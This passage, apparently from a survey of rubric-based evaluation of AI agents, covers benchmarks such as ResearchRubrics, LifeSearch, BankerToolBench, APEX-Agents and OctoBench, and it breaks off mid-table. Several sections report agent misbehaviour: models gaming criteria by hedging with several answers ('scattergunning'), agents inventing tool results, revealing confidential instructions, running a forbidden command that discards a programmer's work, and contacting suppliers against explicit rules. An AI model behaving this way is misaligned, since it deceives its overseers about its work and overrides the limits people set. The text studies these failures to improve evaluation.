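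The vague version leaves the judge to choose the standard. The specific version sets one but includes a word that could be read in different ways, and the examples define that word. Choosing examples also commits the writer to an opinion. A writer who adds "visitor numbers" has decided that they count as evidence about trade, even though they can rise while sales fall. The last version tests whether the agent found the same two towns as the writer.

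Even the third version fails a report that follows one town thoroughly for ten years, because it asks for two towns. The social media criterion likewise fails a report that examines four areas in great depth, because it asks for five. A writer can reduce the damage by giving such a criterion a low weight or allowing partial credit. A judge may also treat examples as a complete list, but this is easier to avoid. Sharma and colleagues tell their judge that the examples are correct but not exhaustive, and that it should use its own judgement about other answers.

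### What examples and machine rewording did to agreement

For the main study, the team gave every request to three commercial agents, made by OpenAI, Google (Gemini) and Perplexity, and collected their reports. Nine people and three judge models graded the resulting 303 reports. The team then changed the wording of the criteria to test whether a judge would still match the human verdicts. The figures for the unchanged criteria are identical to those for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the main study, so this wording experiment apparently used only that judge.

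The original criteria already contained short examples in brackets. To measure their effect, the team had a model delete the examples and leave every other word as it was. In a second test, a model expanded each criterion into one sentence of about 100 words, with more detail, definitions and examples. The table gives the macro F1 between the judge and the human graders:

| Reports by | Verdicts allowed | Examples removed | Original criteria | Machine-expanded criteria |
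|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | two | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | two | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | two | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |
| Perplexity | three | 0.523 | 0.559 | 0.371 |
| Gemini | three | 0.539 | 0.567 | 0.417 |
| OpenAI | three | 0.532 | 0.557 | 0.387 |

With yes-or-no verdicts, the examples improved results by 1.2 to 2.8 points. The gain was small but appeared in all six comparisons. Machine expansion lowered results by 19.3 to 21.6 points. On Perplexity's reports, the judge did hardly better than chance with the expanded criteria.

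Sharma and colleagues suggest that expansion changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria, and conclude that clarity comes from precision, not elaboration. Such a change would fit their instructions to the rewriting model, which were to preserve the original meaning but also to "add any information that may be missing". For the high street, a model might add the length of each trial, the kinds of shop affected and a comparison with streets that stayed open. A report with two well-sourced sales figures would fail this expanded criterion even though it met the human's original. The judge's instructions probably made this worse, since they asked for a list of missing elements with every verdict.

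Sharma and colleagues do not report asking people to grade again with the expanded text, so the judge seems to have applied one criterion and the people another. Even a judge that followed the expanded text perfectly would have disagreed with them, so the experiment doesn't show that judges find long criteria confusing. The test of examples has a milder version of this problem. If the human graders saw the examples, then deleting them gave the judge less information than the people had, and part of the gain from including examples comes from restoring that information. That is a good practical reason to include them, but they might not help as much if the human graders had never seen them.

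In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 reword rubrics for news summaries, health conversations from HealthBench and everyday dialogue, and told it not to add new ideas. The rewording changed the judges' agreement with people by less than 0.01 on each dataset. These texts are much shorter than research reports, and the judges were different, but the result suggests that the added requirements caused the damage in ResearchRubrics, rather than the machine rewording itself.

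Han and Kim also tried a more selective repair, in which five judges applied the rubrics and the model rewrote only the clauses they disagreed on most. On the news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but works with several raters. Agreement with human experts did not improve. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement changed clearly. A model that clarifies an ambiguous clause has to choose one of its meanings, and the judges' verdicts don't show which one people intended. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement among judges to find unclear clauses, then using human labels or the original instructions to decide how to fix them.

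*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) also finds that examples and context improve agreement between judges and people, though the effect depends on the subject and the judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) helps to explain why examples work. It reports that judges agree most closely with human raters when a criterion refers to something visible in the text, and less closely when its meaning depends on an unwritten habit that the raters share, such as comparing a language learner's essay with other learners' essays. A good example makes part of that habit explicit. The study's data can't rule out other causes of the weaker agreement, such as a general tendency among judges to avoid top marks.

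### LifeSearch's rules for leaving room

Making every criterion precise can produce a long list of narrow ones. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this risk in its rules for writing criteria. The benchmark, from the Chinese company Tencent, has 203 research tasks in Chinese and English, based on requests from hired crowd workers, and 4,014 criteria written by experts. It took more than 4,500 hours to build, or a little over an hour per criterion, which is about the same as for ResearchRubrics.

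Under the rules, each criterion should state one requirement and make sense on its own. Writers should look up the relevant facts and include them in the criterion so that the judge doesn't have to search for them. They should also specify units, dates and tolerances. If the requested length is about 100 words, for example, the criterion accepts 80 to 120. Writers should replace vague adjectives with specific requirements, such as "distinguish monthly from annual billing" instead of "be accurate and detailed".

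For open-ended tasks such as recommendations, writers must accept other valid answers. Criteria assess whether the report compares the options properly and respects the user's constraints, and a criterion that depends on one particular example is optional unless the request demands it. Under this rule, the criterion about Ghent and Pontevedra could only be a bonus, while the specific version with examples could be given most of the weight. About 40% of LifeSearch's criteria do name a particular number, event or document, which is reasonable for a question with one answer, such as a city's population in a given year.

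The rules worked well for one graded report. The task asked for a profile of a software project as of 20 July 2026. One criterion required the report to distinguish two popularity counts that are easy to confuse, and gave approximate values for each as examples. The report made the distinction, but its values were a month too recent. The judge passed the report on this criterion and failed it on a separate one about the date, so each criterion checked for one kind of mistake.

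Writers can easily break the first rule. In another case, a single criterion required a report on an automation tool to name two ways of starting a workflow and say that they are mutually exclusive. The report named both but didn't say they were mutually exclusive, so it failed the whole criterion. If the writer had split the criterion in two, the report would have passed the one that asked for the names.

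LifeSearch's rules also ask for positive wording, and a mistake that Han and Kim found in HealthBench supports this. One HealthBench criterion passes a reply only if it does *not* ask the user follow-up questions. Han and Kim tested five judges on an invented reply made up entirely of follow-up questions, and two marked the criterion as met. One of these, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the reply should fail but then passed it. ResearchRubrics may cause similar confusion, because its judge must mark a negative criterion as "satisfied" when the report has the fault. LifeSearch avoids this by having no negative weights, but this leaves it with no direct way to penalise a fault.

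Wang and colleagues did not compare rubrics written under these rules with other rubrics, so their results can't show how much each rule helps. To check the judge, they had two or three experts independently grade 402 criteria. The experts agreed with a kappa of 0.715 and settled their 65 disagreements by discussion. The best of 11 judge set-ups, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the final labels 84.25% of the time and gave the same verdict in all three repeats for 98.8% of the criteria.

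Small inconsistencies still add up over a whole rubric. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which tests medical rubrics including HealthBench, points out that two equally good answers tie only if the judge's verdict is the same on every criterion. If each of 20 verdicts has an independent 98.8% chance of staying the same, at least one will change in about one rubric in five. Splitting a requirement into smaller parts makes each verdict easier but adds more chances for an accidental difference.

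The team then compared the rubric's results with people's overall impressions. For 30 tasks, annotators ranked complete reports by seven agents. The resulting order of the agents correlated with the rubric's at 0.89, where 1 would mean identical orders, and the top four places were the same. This is modest evidence because there were only seven agents. The rubric's own order also varied with the set of tasks, with Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro above Kimi-K3 on these 30 tasks but below it on all 203.

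The scores also depend on how demanding the writers chose to be. During quality control, the team checked low-scoring tasks for flaws and tightened tasks that seemed too easy. GPT-5.6 Sol scores highest at 63.4%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 56.1%, and the other ten agents score below 50%. Even the top agent misses many of the details these experts wanted, but a user would not necessarily find a third of the report inadequate.

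### Partial credit

A precise criterion often has more than one part, and a report may meet only some of them. ResearchRubrics therefore lets its judge choose from three verdicts: satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) and not satisfied (0). Sharma and colleagues compared this with a version that allows only two. Across three judges and three agents, agreement with the human graders, measured by macro F1, was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without better separating good reports from bad ones.

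Part of that drop is a matter of arithmetic. With three verdicts there are more ways to be wrong, and random guessing scores about 0.33 instead of 0.5. The team also didn't grade the reports again with a yes-or-no question. It took the existing verdicts and counted every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", which turns some disagreements into agreements. Suppose people and a judge grade the same 100 criteria:

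| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partially | Judge: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: satisfied | 37 | 9 | 4 |
| People: partially | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| People: not satisfied | 5 | 9 | 16 |

They agree on 37 + 6 + 16 = 59 criteria. The F1 scores for the three verdicts are 0.74, 0.27 and 0.57, so macro F1 is 0.53. If "partially" and "not satisfied" are merged, the 6 + 9 = 15 cases in which one side chose the first and the other side chose the second count as agreement. Agreement rises to 74 and macro F1 to 0.74. In this invented example, merging the two verdicts is enough to reproduce the whole difference that Sharma and colleagues found.

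The middle verdict is the hardest to agree on, but disagreements about it change the score less. With three verdicts and equal weights, 32 of the disagreements in this example change the score by half a criterion and 9 change it by a whole one, for a total of 25 criteria. With two verdicts, 26 disagreements each change it by a whole criterion, so the average size of the error is almost the same. To find out whether partial credit makes scores less accurate, researchers would need to ask people and judges for yes-or-no verdicts separately, then compare the total scores as well as the labels.

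Merging the three verdicts into two, so that a partly met criterion counts as not met, makes scoring strict about merits but lenient about faults, though Sharma and colleagues describe the two-verdict version as strict. In their illustration, a report fully meets a criterion worth 5, fails one worth 3 and partly shows a fault worth −4. With three verdicts, it earns 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 points out of 8, or 0.375. With two, the partial fault counts as absent, so the report earns 5 out of 8, or 0.625.

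The two versions ranked the agents in the same order. Google's agent scored 67.7% with three verdicts and 61.5% with two, OpenAI's 66.4% and 59.7%, and Perplexity's 56.6% and 48.7%. The gap between the best and worst agents was slightly wider with two verdicts, which gives the team's conclusion some support. Later projects have also preferred two verdicts. EvalScope's *ResearchRubrics*, which adapts the benchmark for a general testing toolkit, reports a two-verdict score, and LifeSearch uses only pass or fail. Splitting a criterion with several parts usually achieves the purpose of partial credit and also records which part was missing.

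### Do longer reports score higher?

If a criterion requires only that something be present, adding text to a report can help meet it and can't hurt. In ResearchRubrics, Google's agent wrote about 7,500 words per report, OpenAI's 6,300 and Perplexity's 1,800, and their scores fell in the same order, with Google's highest. Three agents are too few to establish a pattern, so Sharma and colleagues also compared reports written by the same agent. The correlation between length and score was 0.20 to 0.28 for Google's agent, 0.24 to 0.27 for OpenAI's, and 0.10 to 0.17 for Perplexity's, which is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Even at 0.28, length accounts for only about 8% of the variation in scores.

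Longer reports may score higher because they include more of the content the criteria require, which is legitimate. The judge may also favour length itself, even when it checks one criterion at a time. Sharma and colleagues lean towards the first explanation but acknowledge that they can't separate the two with their data. A third possibility is that some requests both need long reports and have easier rubrics. Researchers could test directly for a length bias by padding reports with sentences that meet no criterion and checking whether the verdicts change.

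LifeSearch shows a stronger link between length and score, but the comparison is between agents. Across its 12 agents, average report length and score have a rank correlation of 0.60, which falls to 0.48 without GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent that wrote by far the longest reports. More capable agents may also write more because they find more material. Length alone was not enough for a high score. Gemini-3.6-Flash wrote slightly more than Hy4 Preview, about 10,300 characters against 10,000, but scored 34.7% against 49.7%.

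Wang and colleagues tell their judge not to be lenient because a report is long or well organised, and not to fail one because it is short. They did not measure whether this instruction works, and it can't remove the advantage of covering more material. A rubric can remove that advantage only if some criteria penalise material that doesn't belong. One LifeSearch task asked for research papers on winter wheat, and a criterion required every paper listed to be about that crop. A report that included a paper on spring wheat failed this criterion, so a shorter list without that paper would have scored higher. Such criteria matter more when developers use the score to train a model, because the model can learn to add text just to gain points.

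## BankerToolBench: long rubrics for professional work

Much office work ends in spreadsheets and slide decks. Unlike a research report, which a judge can read from start to finish, these files can have mistakes in formulas that don't show on the page. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) grades such files with rubrics that average 150 criteria. Its 100 tasks come from the work of junior investment bankers, who prepare the analysis behind company mergers, share sales and large loans. Bankers who did the tasks took an average of five hours per task, and up to 21 hours.

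The agent receives a folder of documents and a request written as a senior banker might phrase it. It can look up market data, US company filings and logos, but can't use the internet. Most tasks (86%) require an Excel workbook, about half require a PowerPoint deck, and 36% require Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files together. In one task, the agent must work out whether buying General Dynamics would raise or lower Raytheon's earnings per share. The workbook must include switches for assumptions such as the tax treatment, so that a banker can change them and see the result update.

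### Who wrote the rubrics

The developer, Handshake AI, recruited 172 bankers from its own network of professionals. They worked for more than 5,700 hours, or about 57 hours per task, twice as long as ResearchRubrics took. Each had at least two years' experience in investment banking, and the average was 3.4. Before contributing, they had to pass a test of banking knowledge and accuracy, and to complete a day of training on rubrics. In the assessments, they also had to draft new criteria and find faults in existing requests, criteria and files.

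Each task's author started from a job they had done at their bank. They wrote the request, did the work to create a reference answer, and compared that answer with an AI agent's attempt before writing the rubric. A second banker reviewed everything and sent it back until both were satisfied. Two more bankers then had to accept the task, and a single rejection returned it to the second banker. At least four bankers agreed on each rubric and its weights. Seeing an agent's attempt shows an author which mistakes to expect, but it can also lead them to write criteria that fit only that attempt, so reviewers looked for such criteria.

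### Why the rubrics grew so long

Before anyone wrote final rubrics, committees of bankers marked human and AI work without any criteria. Different bankers pointed out different flaws in the same files, so the team concluded that grading this work well requires many criteria. The bankers sorted the flaws into six categories: technical correctness, presentation, following instructions, transparency about sources and assumptions, consistency between files, and disclosure of risks.

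The committees then struggled to agree on criteria, and rubrics for similar tasks varied haphazardly. To make them more uniform, the team gave rubric writers criteria drafted by a language model, targets for how much each category should count, and templates in which a banker only had to fill in a key value. ResearchRubrics had ruled out model-written drafts. Neither team compared rubrics written both ways, so it isn't clear whether BankerToolBench gained consistency but missed criteria that the templates left out.

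Each criterion has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical), and a task's score is the weighted share of criteria met. These examples come from the Raytheon task and from a valuation of Uber:

| Criterion, shortened | Weight | Verdict | Judge's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raytheon: the balance sheet balances | 10 | not met | Assets are 162,861, but liabilities and equity are 161,059 |
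| Raytheon: money raised and money spent both equal $122,625.8 million, give or take $6,130 million | 10 | met | The workbook shows 119,332.1 |
| Raytheon: all calculated values are formulas | 10 | not met | One income figure is a typed-in number |
| Uber: all calculated values are formulas | 10 | not met | The workbook contains no formulas at all |
| Uber: the business is worth $84,508.5 million, give or take 5% | 10 | not met | The workbook shows 174,712 |
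| Uber: the discount periods run from 0.5 to 6.5 years | 5 | met | The row contains those seven values |

The two criteria about formulas come from the same template. One agent lost ten points for a typed-in number and the other lost ten for a workbook that could not calculate anything, so a reader can't tell from the verdicts alone whether a workbook needs a small repair or a complete rebuild.

The criterion on Uber's value has a more serious problem. The request specifies a discount rate and the multiple of earnings to apply at the end, but no growth rate for sales. The banker's reference answer assumes 7% a year, while the agent assumed about 12.5% in the first year and rising profit margins. Unless the task's files supply a growth rate, an agent can meet this criterion only if its forecast is close to the banker's. The criterion resembles the one in the high-street example that accepted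 evidence only from Ghent and Pontevedra, and it carries the highest possible weight. A fairer version would check that the value follows from the agent's own forecast, and a separate criterion would check whether that forecast is reasonable.

Unstated expectations also lower scores more generally. When bankers added the relevant conventions and the expected layout to the requests, the agents' scores rose. A junior banker would already know many of these conventions, so it is reasonable to test for them. But a low score can mean that an agent couldn't do the work or that it didn't know what the bank wanted.

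### Rubric scores and bankers' opinions

GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models, scored 58.1% but met every critical criterion on only 2% of tasks. Most of the models dated from late 2025 or early 2026, so newer ones would probably do better.

Lau and colleagues also asked 21 bankers to rate files by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 without using the rubrics. In 172 ratings, nobody called a file ready to send. Files with a rubric score of at least 80% were 3.35 times as likely as the others to need only light edits or none. One banker's opinion predicted another's about as well, with a ratio of 3.68. However, the team chose the 80% threshold because it gave the highest ratio on these same ratings, so the rubric would probably do less well on new ones. Bankers disagreed a lot about whole files. When one rated a file favourably, a second gave the same rating less than half the time.

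In blind pairwise comparisons, bankers almost always preferred GPT-5.4's files to those of Grok 4, which had a much lower rubric score. Against Claude Opus 4.6, which scored only about five points lower, they preferred GPT-5.4's work 75.9% of the time overall and 82.6% of the time for accuracy, but only 51.7% for formatting. When questioned afterwards, many admitted they had not checked whether key values were formulas. An expert's overall judgement can therefore miss something the same expert considers essential, and a rubric prevents this by requiring graders to check for it.

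The exact weights had little effect on the models' ranking. The team recalculated the results with equal weights, with a much steeper scale, and with each category's weight tripled in turn. GPT-5.4 always came first, and no model moved more than one place. With 150 criteria, changing any one weight has little effect on the total, although individual tasks' scores may still shift.

### What plain text leaves out

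A spreadsheet cell can show 6,592 because the agent typed that number or because a formula calculates it from other cells. Only the formula updates when someone changes an assumption. In one merger task, GPT-5.4 did all the calculations in a separate program and copied the results into the workbook, which scored 22%.

Many judges convert files to plain text before reading them. If the conversion keeps only the displayed values, both kinds of cell become "6,592", and the judge can't tell whether one sheet takes a figure from another or repeats it. Text taken from a slide also omits the slide's layout, so a judge may not notice that a table runs off the edge or that a heading has the wrong colour.

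BankerToolBench therefore uses a judge that is itself an agent. The judge, called Gandalf, works as follows:

1. It starts after the first agent has finished and works on a temporary copy of that agent's folder. A separate, restricted user account prevents it from changing the original work.
2. It receives the request, the agent's final message, a list of criteria without their weights, and a general guide to banking conventions.
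3. For each criterion, it decides which files to open and which checks to run. It can open Excel and PowerPoint files in their original formats, write and run code, and look up the same market data and filings as the first agent.
4. It follows up on what it finds. In the Raytheon task, it noticed that the two sides of a balance sheet differed by 1,802, then confirmed that the agent had left out an item of exactly that amount.
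5. It records a verdict for each criterion, with its reasoning and evidence such as a cell's address and contents. If any verdicts are missing or unreadable, the program asks again for those criteria only.

PaperBench's judge also selects files, but it does this by ranking their names and can't run anything. Gandalf can run code to test a claim, and it checked the Uber workbook for formulas with a short script that counted them.

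### Comparing four judges with bankers' verdicts

In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), Gandalf's developers tested it against three other judges, using one agent run for each of 24 BankerToolBench tasks. Two practising bankers opened the original files and independently judged all 2,464 criteria. They agreed on 92.1% of them (kappa 0.82), and a senior reviewer settled the disagreements and corrected other labels where necessary. Bankers agreed far more often about single criteria than about whole files, although a yes-or-no verdict is easier to agree on than a rating from one to five.

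The team then repeated the comparison on 24 personal errands, such as arranging appointments and sending messages, with 396 criteria. All four judges in this table used Gemini 3 Flash, and the costs are for one pass over the 24 tasks:

| Judge | What it does | Wrong verdicts, banking | Cost | Wrong verdicts, errands | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Opens files and chooses its own checks | 9.2% | $9.81 | 5.3% | $7.68 |
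| Archipelago | Reads text extracted from changed files, one criterion at a time | 10.3% | $46.73 | 21.8% | $1.53 |
| AutoRubric | Reads only the trajectory, one criterion at a time | 11.1% | $80.92 | 7.6% | $1.43 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Follows a fixed procedure to find and read files | 18.5% | $53.25 | 19.8% | $12.12 |

On the banking tasks, Gandalf's lead over Archipelago is small enough that it could be due to chance. This is surprising if converting files to plain text loses so much information. One likely reason is that many criteria state the number to look for, and the conversion preserves numbers. AutoRubric isn't given the files, but agents usually build workbooks by writing code, so the trajectory often contains the formulas. Gandalf's clearest advantage here is its lower price, because it grades about half a rubric in one session and reuses what it has already opened, whereas Archipelago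 and AutoRubric resend the evidence for every criterion.

The gap is much wider on the errands, where a criterion may depend on whether the agent really sent a message or created a calendar entry. Extracted text often doesn't show this, but the trajectory usually does, which would explain why AutoRubric came close to Gandalf at a fifth of the cost. Nobody outside the company can check these results, because the errands dataset is private.

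The choice of model also matters. Dücker and colleagues mainly report the F1 score for unmet criteria, since 66.3% of the banking criteria were met. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf scored 0.864 and Archipelago 0.852. With GPT-5.4, Gandalf rose to 0.892 while Archipelago fell to 0.765, because it wrongly marked many more criteria as unmet. A stricter model may assume that anything missing from the extracted text is also missing from the work.

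These tests don't show which parts of Gandalf's design make it accurate. Removing the guide to banking conventions, the market data tools or both made no clear difference. RewardKit, a judge that another team developed at the same time, also opens files and chooses its own checks. It was about as accurate as Gandalf with three of four models, slightly less accurate with the fourth, and 24% to 44% cheaper with all four. This suggests that the accuracy comes from letting an agent inspect the files, though the tests did not include a version of Gandalf without that ability.

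The number of criteria per session had a modest effect on F1, which was 0.858 with 64 criteria, 0.880 with 16 and 0.870 with 4. The cost rose from $9.87 to $25.72 and then $71.85 as sessions got smaller. RubricEval had found that separate calls were more reliable than one pass through a whole list. Here, groups of 16 did at least as well as groups of 4 and cost about a third as much.

### Errors that remain

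Gandalf made few errors when checking for a stated number (4.8%) or a required section (4.9%), but more when judging visual presentation (16.1%) or tracing values between sheets and files (15.4%). Archipelago's error rates on the two harder kinds of criteria were almost the same, at 16.2% and 14.5%. Access to the original files has therefore not yet solved the layout and link problems that were meant to justify it.

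Two judges with similar F1 scores can also give an agent very different marks. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf wrongly accepted about 115 criteria and wrongly rejected 111, so its mistakes nearly cancelled out. With GPT-6.1-Sol, its F1 was 0.015 lower, but it wrongly accepted about 22 criteria and wrongly rejected 266. Ignoring weights, the first version would put the share of criteria met at the correct 66%, and the second at 56%. A developer who changes the judge's model could mistake that ten-point drop for a decline in the agents' work.

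Lau and colleagues had earlier checked Gandalf on 1,356 criteria from 13 tasks and found it accurate on 88.2%. The two bankers in that check agreed with each other on only 84.6%, and the team concluded that the judge was about as reliable as a trained human. It is fairer to compare Gandalf's accuracy with how often each banker matched the final labels. It falls between their rates of 90.9% and 85.8%, though the bankers' own verdicts had helped to determine those labels. Gandalf did worst on criteria about following instructions, where it passed 39.6% of those the bankers had failed, compared with 13.2% for technical correctness.

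### APEX-Agents: a few criteria, all of them essential

The original version of *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law. Each task has one to ten yes-or-no criteria, about four on average. The criteria cover only the task's essential requirements, and an agent passes only if it meets all of them.

The rubrics can be this short because in 422 of the 480 tasks the agent only has to reply with a message, such as a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places. The work may involve many files, but the judge can check the answer against one number. Archipelago, which Mercor built for this benchmark, gave the correct verdict on 98.5% of 747 labelled criteria. To check the rubrics, experts who hadn't worked on them did 96 of the tasks from scratch, which revealed minor problems in 10%.

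Requiring an answer to meet every criterion works much better with a short rubric than a long one. The original APEX-Agents judge wrongly failed 1.9% of met criteria. If those mistakes were independent, a perfect answer to a task with four criteria would pass about 93% of the time. In the check on 13 BankerToolBench tasks, Gandalf wrongly failed 6.7% of met criteria. Under the same assumption, a perfect workbook with 20 critical criteria would pass only about 25% of the time. Judging mistakes may therefore explain part of GPT-5.4's 2% result, and the weighted score is a better guide to how much of the work an agent did correctly.

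Short rubrics can still have loopholes. In July 2026, Mercor found that models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call this "scattergunning" in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. It worked because the criteria checked only that the right answer was present, so extra wrong answers did not lower the score. The new version keeps 80 tasks for each profession, with files that support only one answer. It also includes a warning to agents not to hedge and uses a new judge that gives no credit for hedged answers.

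The new judge is better at spotting hedging, but it wrongly failed 8.0% of correct answers on a labelled test set, up from 5.3%. Mercor accepted this trade-off. If the 8.0% rate applied evenly, a perfect agent would pass a four-criterion task only 72% of the time. The best agent scores above that, so the mistakes are probably more common in the test set than in ordinary grading, or concentrated in a few tasks.

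Scores have risen quickly. The best agent in the January 2026 paper, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 24.0% of tasks. When version 1.1 appeared in September, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 68.6%. The page for Mercor's *APEX newsletter* lists more recent scores of 82.4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 73.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, with margins of error between four and five points. The change from 24.0% to 82.4% overstates the agents' progress, because Mercor made the tasks clearer in between. But agents had already improved greatly on the original tasks. Shortly before the revision, the top scores on the leaderboard on Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* page were 67.9% in law, 67.3% in consulting and 55.7% in banking, compared with between 22% and 28% for the best original results. Part of that rise may come from hedging or from a change in the main measure, since the page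 ranked agents by the average share of criteria met.

### Yes-or-no checks combined with expert ratings

A consulting report can have correct numbers and still be poor. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), former consultants graded responses to 70 tasks in two ways. They applied about 15 yes-or-no checks specific to each task, and they rated every response from 0 to 3 on the same five criteria: accurate data, sound analysis, relevance, correct execution and usable format.

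The team first drafted a more detailed structure, with seven general criteria and additional ones for each type of task. Before grading began, a consultant with more than 15 years' experience reviewed the draft, aiming to make the criteria cover every aspect of quality without overlapping and to spare graders the mental effort of redundant judgements. The team then reduced the general criteria to five and moved the requirements for particular types of task into the yes-or-no checks.

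The combined score weights the share of checks passed and the average rating equally, but any rating of 0 reduces the whole score to 0. For example, a report that passes 12 of 15 checks and receives ratings of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 scores 80, because it passes 80% of the checks and its average rating of 2.4 is 80% of the maximum of 3. The benchmark has a separate rule for whether a report is acceptable, which requires at least 80% of the checks, an average rating of at least 2.5 and no zeros. This report isn't acceptable because its average rating is too low.

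Across three agents, 59 of 210 responses passed at least 80% of the checks, but only 29 of those were acceptable once the ratings were taken into account. The other 30 had most of the required details but fell short of the experts' standard. Broad criteria can therefore catch weaknesses that a list of specific checks misses.

The simpler structure still left some overlap. Ratings on the five criteria had an average correlation of about 0.60, and the correlation between accurate data and correct execution reached 0.74. Asthana and colleagues think the five criteria probably measure only two or three separate qualities. Another possible cause is that one person gave all five ratings, so a good or bad impression of the response could affect every one. A second expert reviewed each set of ratings but did not grade the response independently, so the study has no kappa to show how reliable the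 ratings are. A kappa would be useful because the bankers in BankerToolBench disagreed about whole files, and a single expert's rating of 2 instead of 3 can decide whether a report is acceptable.

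## OctoBench and Agent-ValueBench: criteria for how an agent behaves

A rubric that covers only the finished product can reward misconduct. Suppose the manager who asked for the courier memo had also told the agent never to contact suppliers without permission. The agent emails the rival anyway, learns that its quote leaves out Saturday deliveries, and says so in the memo. The memo now meets the criterion that the earlier memo failed, so its score rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Only the trajectory shows that the agent broke a rule.

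A program can check some of this conduct. *AgentHarm* (2024), a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, combined handwritten program checks with narrow questions to a judge. In the courier case, a script could search the log for outgoing emails, and a judge would only have to decide whether the agent had used one of them to ask the rival about its quote. Such a narrow question leaves little room for error, but someone has to write the code for each task and foresee how an agent might misbehave. When an agent works under dozens of rules, it is easier to write the rules as criteria and have a judge read the trajectory.

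### OctoBench: coding agents under many instructions

*OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents follow all the instructions that apply to them. These agents run inside a *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and adds its own instructions. OctoBench uses three existing scaffolds: Claude Code, Kilo and Droid. Besides the user's request, an agent may have to follow the scaffold's system prompt, reminders that appear during the run, a file of project rules, guides to particular skills, notes from earlier work and the definitions of its tools. The benchmark has 217 tasks, with an average of 33 yes-or-no criteria each.

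The research team wrote 72 tasks by hand and used a model to expand them to 217. An agent based on GPT-5.1 attempted each task 16 times, and GPT-5.1 then read every trajectory, drafted criteria and merged the resulting lists. The trajectories were necessary because users never see some instructions, such as the scaffold's reminders, and others apply only after the agent takes a certain action. People mainly reviewed the criteria, although Peng and colleagues, who later used OctoBench to test judges, describe them as human-written.

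That review included a manual check of a fifth of the lists and an audit of a sample by two people working independently. More than 95% of the sampled criteria were clear, rested on explicit evidence and didn't duplicate or contradict others. Some of the faulty criteria combined several requirements, relied on an unstated rule or didn't make clear when they applied. Most of these faults concerned tools and skills, where a rule may cover several steps.

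Of the 7,098 criteria, 79% concern compliance with required formats, styles and policies. Only 12.5% ask whether the agent wrote the required code. Software tests would miss many breaches of the first kind:

| Source of the instruction | Example of a breach | Why the tests could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Project rules | The agent ignores the team's naming convention | The code runs the same way under any names |
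| Skill guide | The agent writes its own script instead of using the prescribed skill | Both methods produce the same file |
| Tool definitions | The agent reports a result that no tool returned | The invented result appears only in a message |
| System prompt | The agent reveals a confidential instruction | The tests never read the conversation |

The last row describes the assistant that rightly refused to paste a secret key but cited its hidden instruction as the reason. A script that searched the reply for the key would pass this run, and a judge asked whether the reply was safe might well approve it. The rubric therefore needs separate criteria for withholding the key, which this run meets, and keeping the instruction private, which it fails. A judge can still confuse the two, and the best judge that Peng and colleagues tested on OctoBench runs had a balanced accuracy of 89.4%.

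Ding and colleagues tested eight models from late 2025. On average, the models met between 80% and 86% of the criteria that applied to a run, but they met all of them on only 10% to 28% of tasks. Ding and colleagues take this gap as evidence that agents are fragile over long tasks, but much of it comes from requiring an agent to meet every criterion. If an agent had an independent 85.6% chance of meeting each of 30 criteria, it would meet all 30 about 1% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, which averaged 85.6%, met every criterion on 28% of tasks, so its failures must be concentrated in some tasks.

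They also describe their results as a gap between solving a task and following the rules. But both figures come from the same checklist, so we can't tell from them how often an agent wrote working code while breaking a rule. To find that out, researchers would have to run software tests on the same attempts and compare the results.

In another experiment, the team told four models which criteria they had failed and let them try again. The share of tasks with full compliance rose by 7 to 17 percentage points. The agents could evidently follow many of the rules they had broken, but the second request stated those rules explicitly, which made them much harder to overlook.

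The 217 main tasks contain no contradictory instructions, so that every criterion has one right answer. Another 32 tasks each contain one contradiction. In one scenario, the system prompt forbids a command that can permanently discard a programmer's work, and the user asks the agent to run it. Six of the eight models always refused. ChatGLM-4.6 always ran the command, though in one run it first checked the state of the project and suggested making backups. That run could have passed a criterion that asked whether the agent was careful, so the criterion should name the forbidden action instead. The scenario results come from few tasks, so the exact percentages matter less than the examples.

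### When the situation never arises

Many rules about conduct are conditional. For example, a reasonable criterion might require the agent to find the cause of a tool error before trying again. If no tool returns an error in a run, the agent has neither followed the rule nor broken it, but a judge that must answer yes or no will often answer yes because it finds no violation.

Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, address this directly in their judge's prompt. DRACO is a method for training agents, and a model writes its criteria, but the rule works equally well for criteria written by people. The judge gives each criterion +1 for a pass, −1 for a fail or 0 for "not applicable", and the prompt says that a conditional criterion must receive 0 if its trigger never occurred. The score leaves these criteria out altogether:

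score = (passes − fails) ÷ (passes + fails)

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. Four of them concern errors, and no error occurs. The agent meets four of the other six.

| How the four untriggered criteria count | Share of criteria met | DRACO's score |
|---|---|---|
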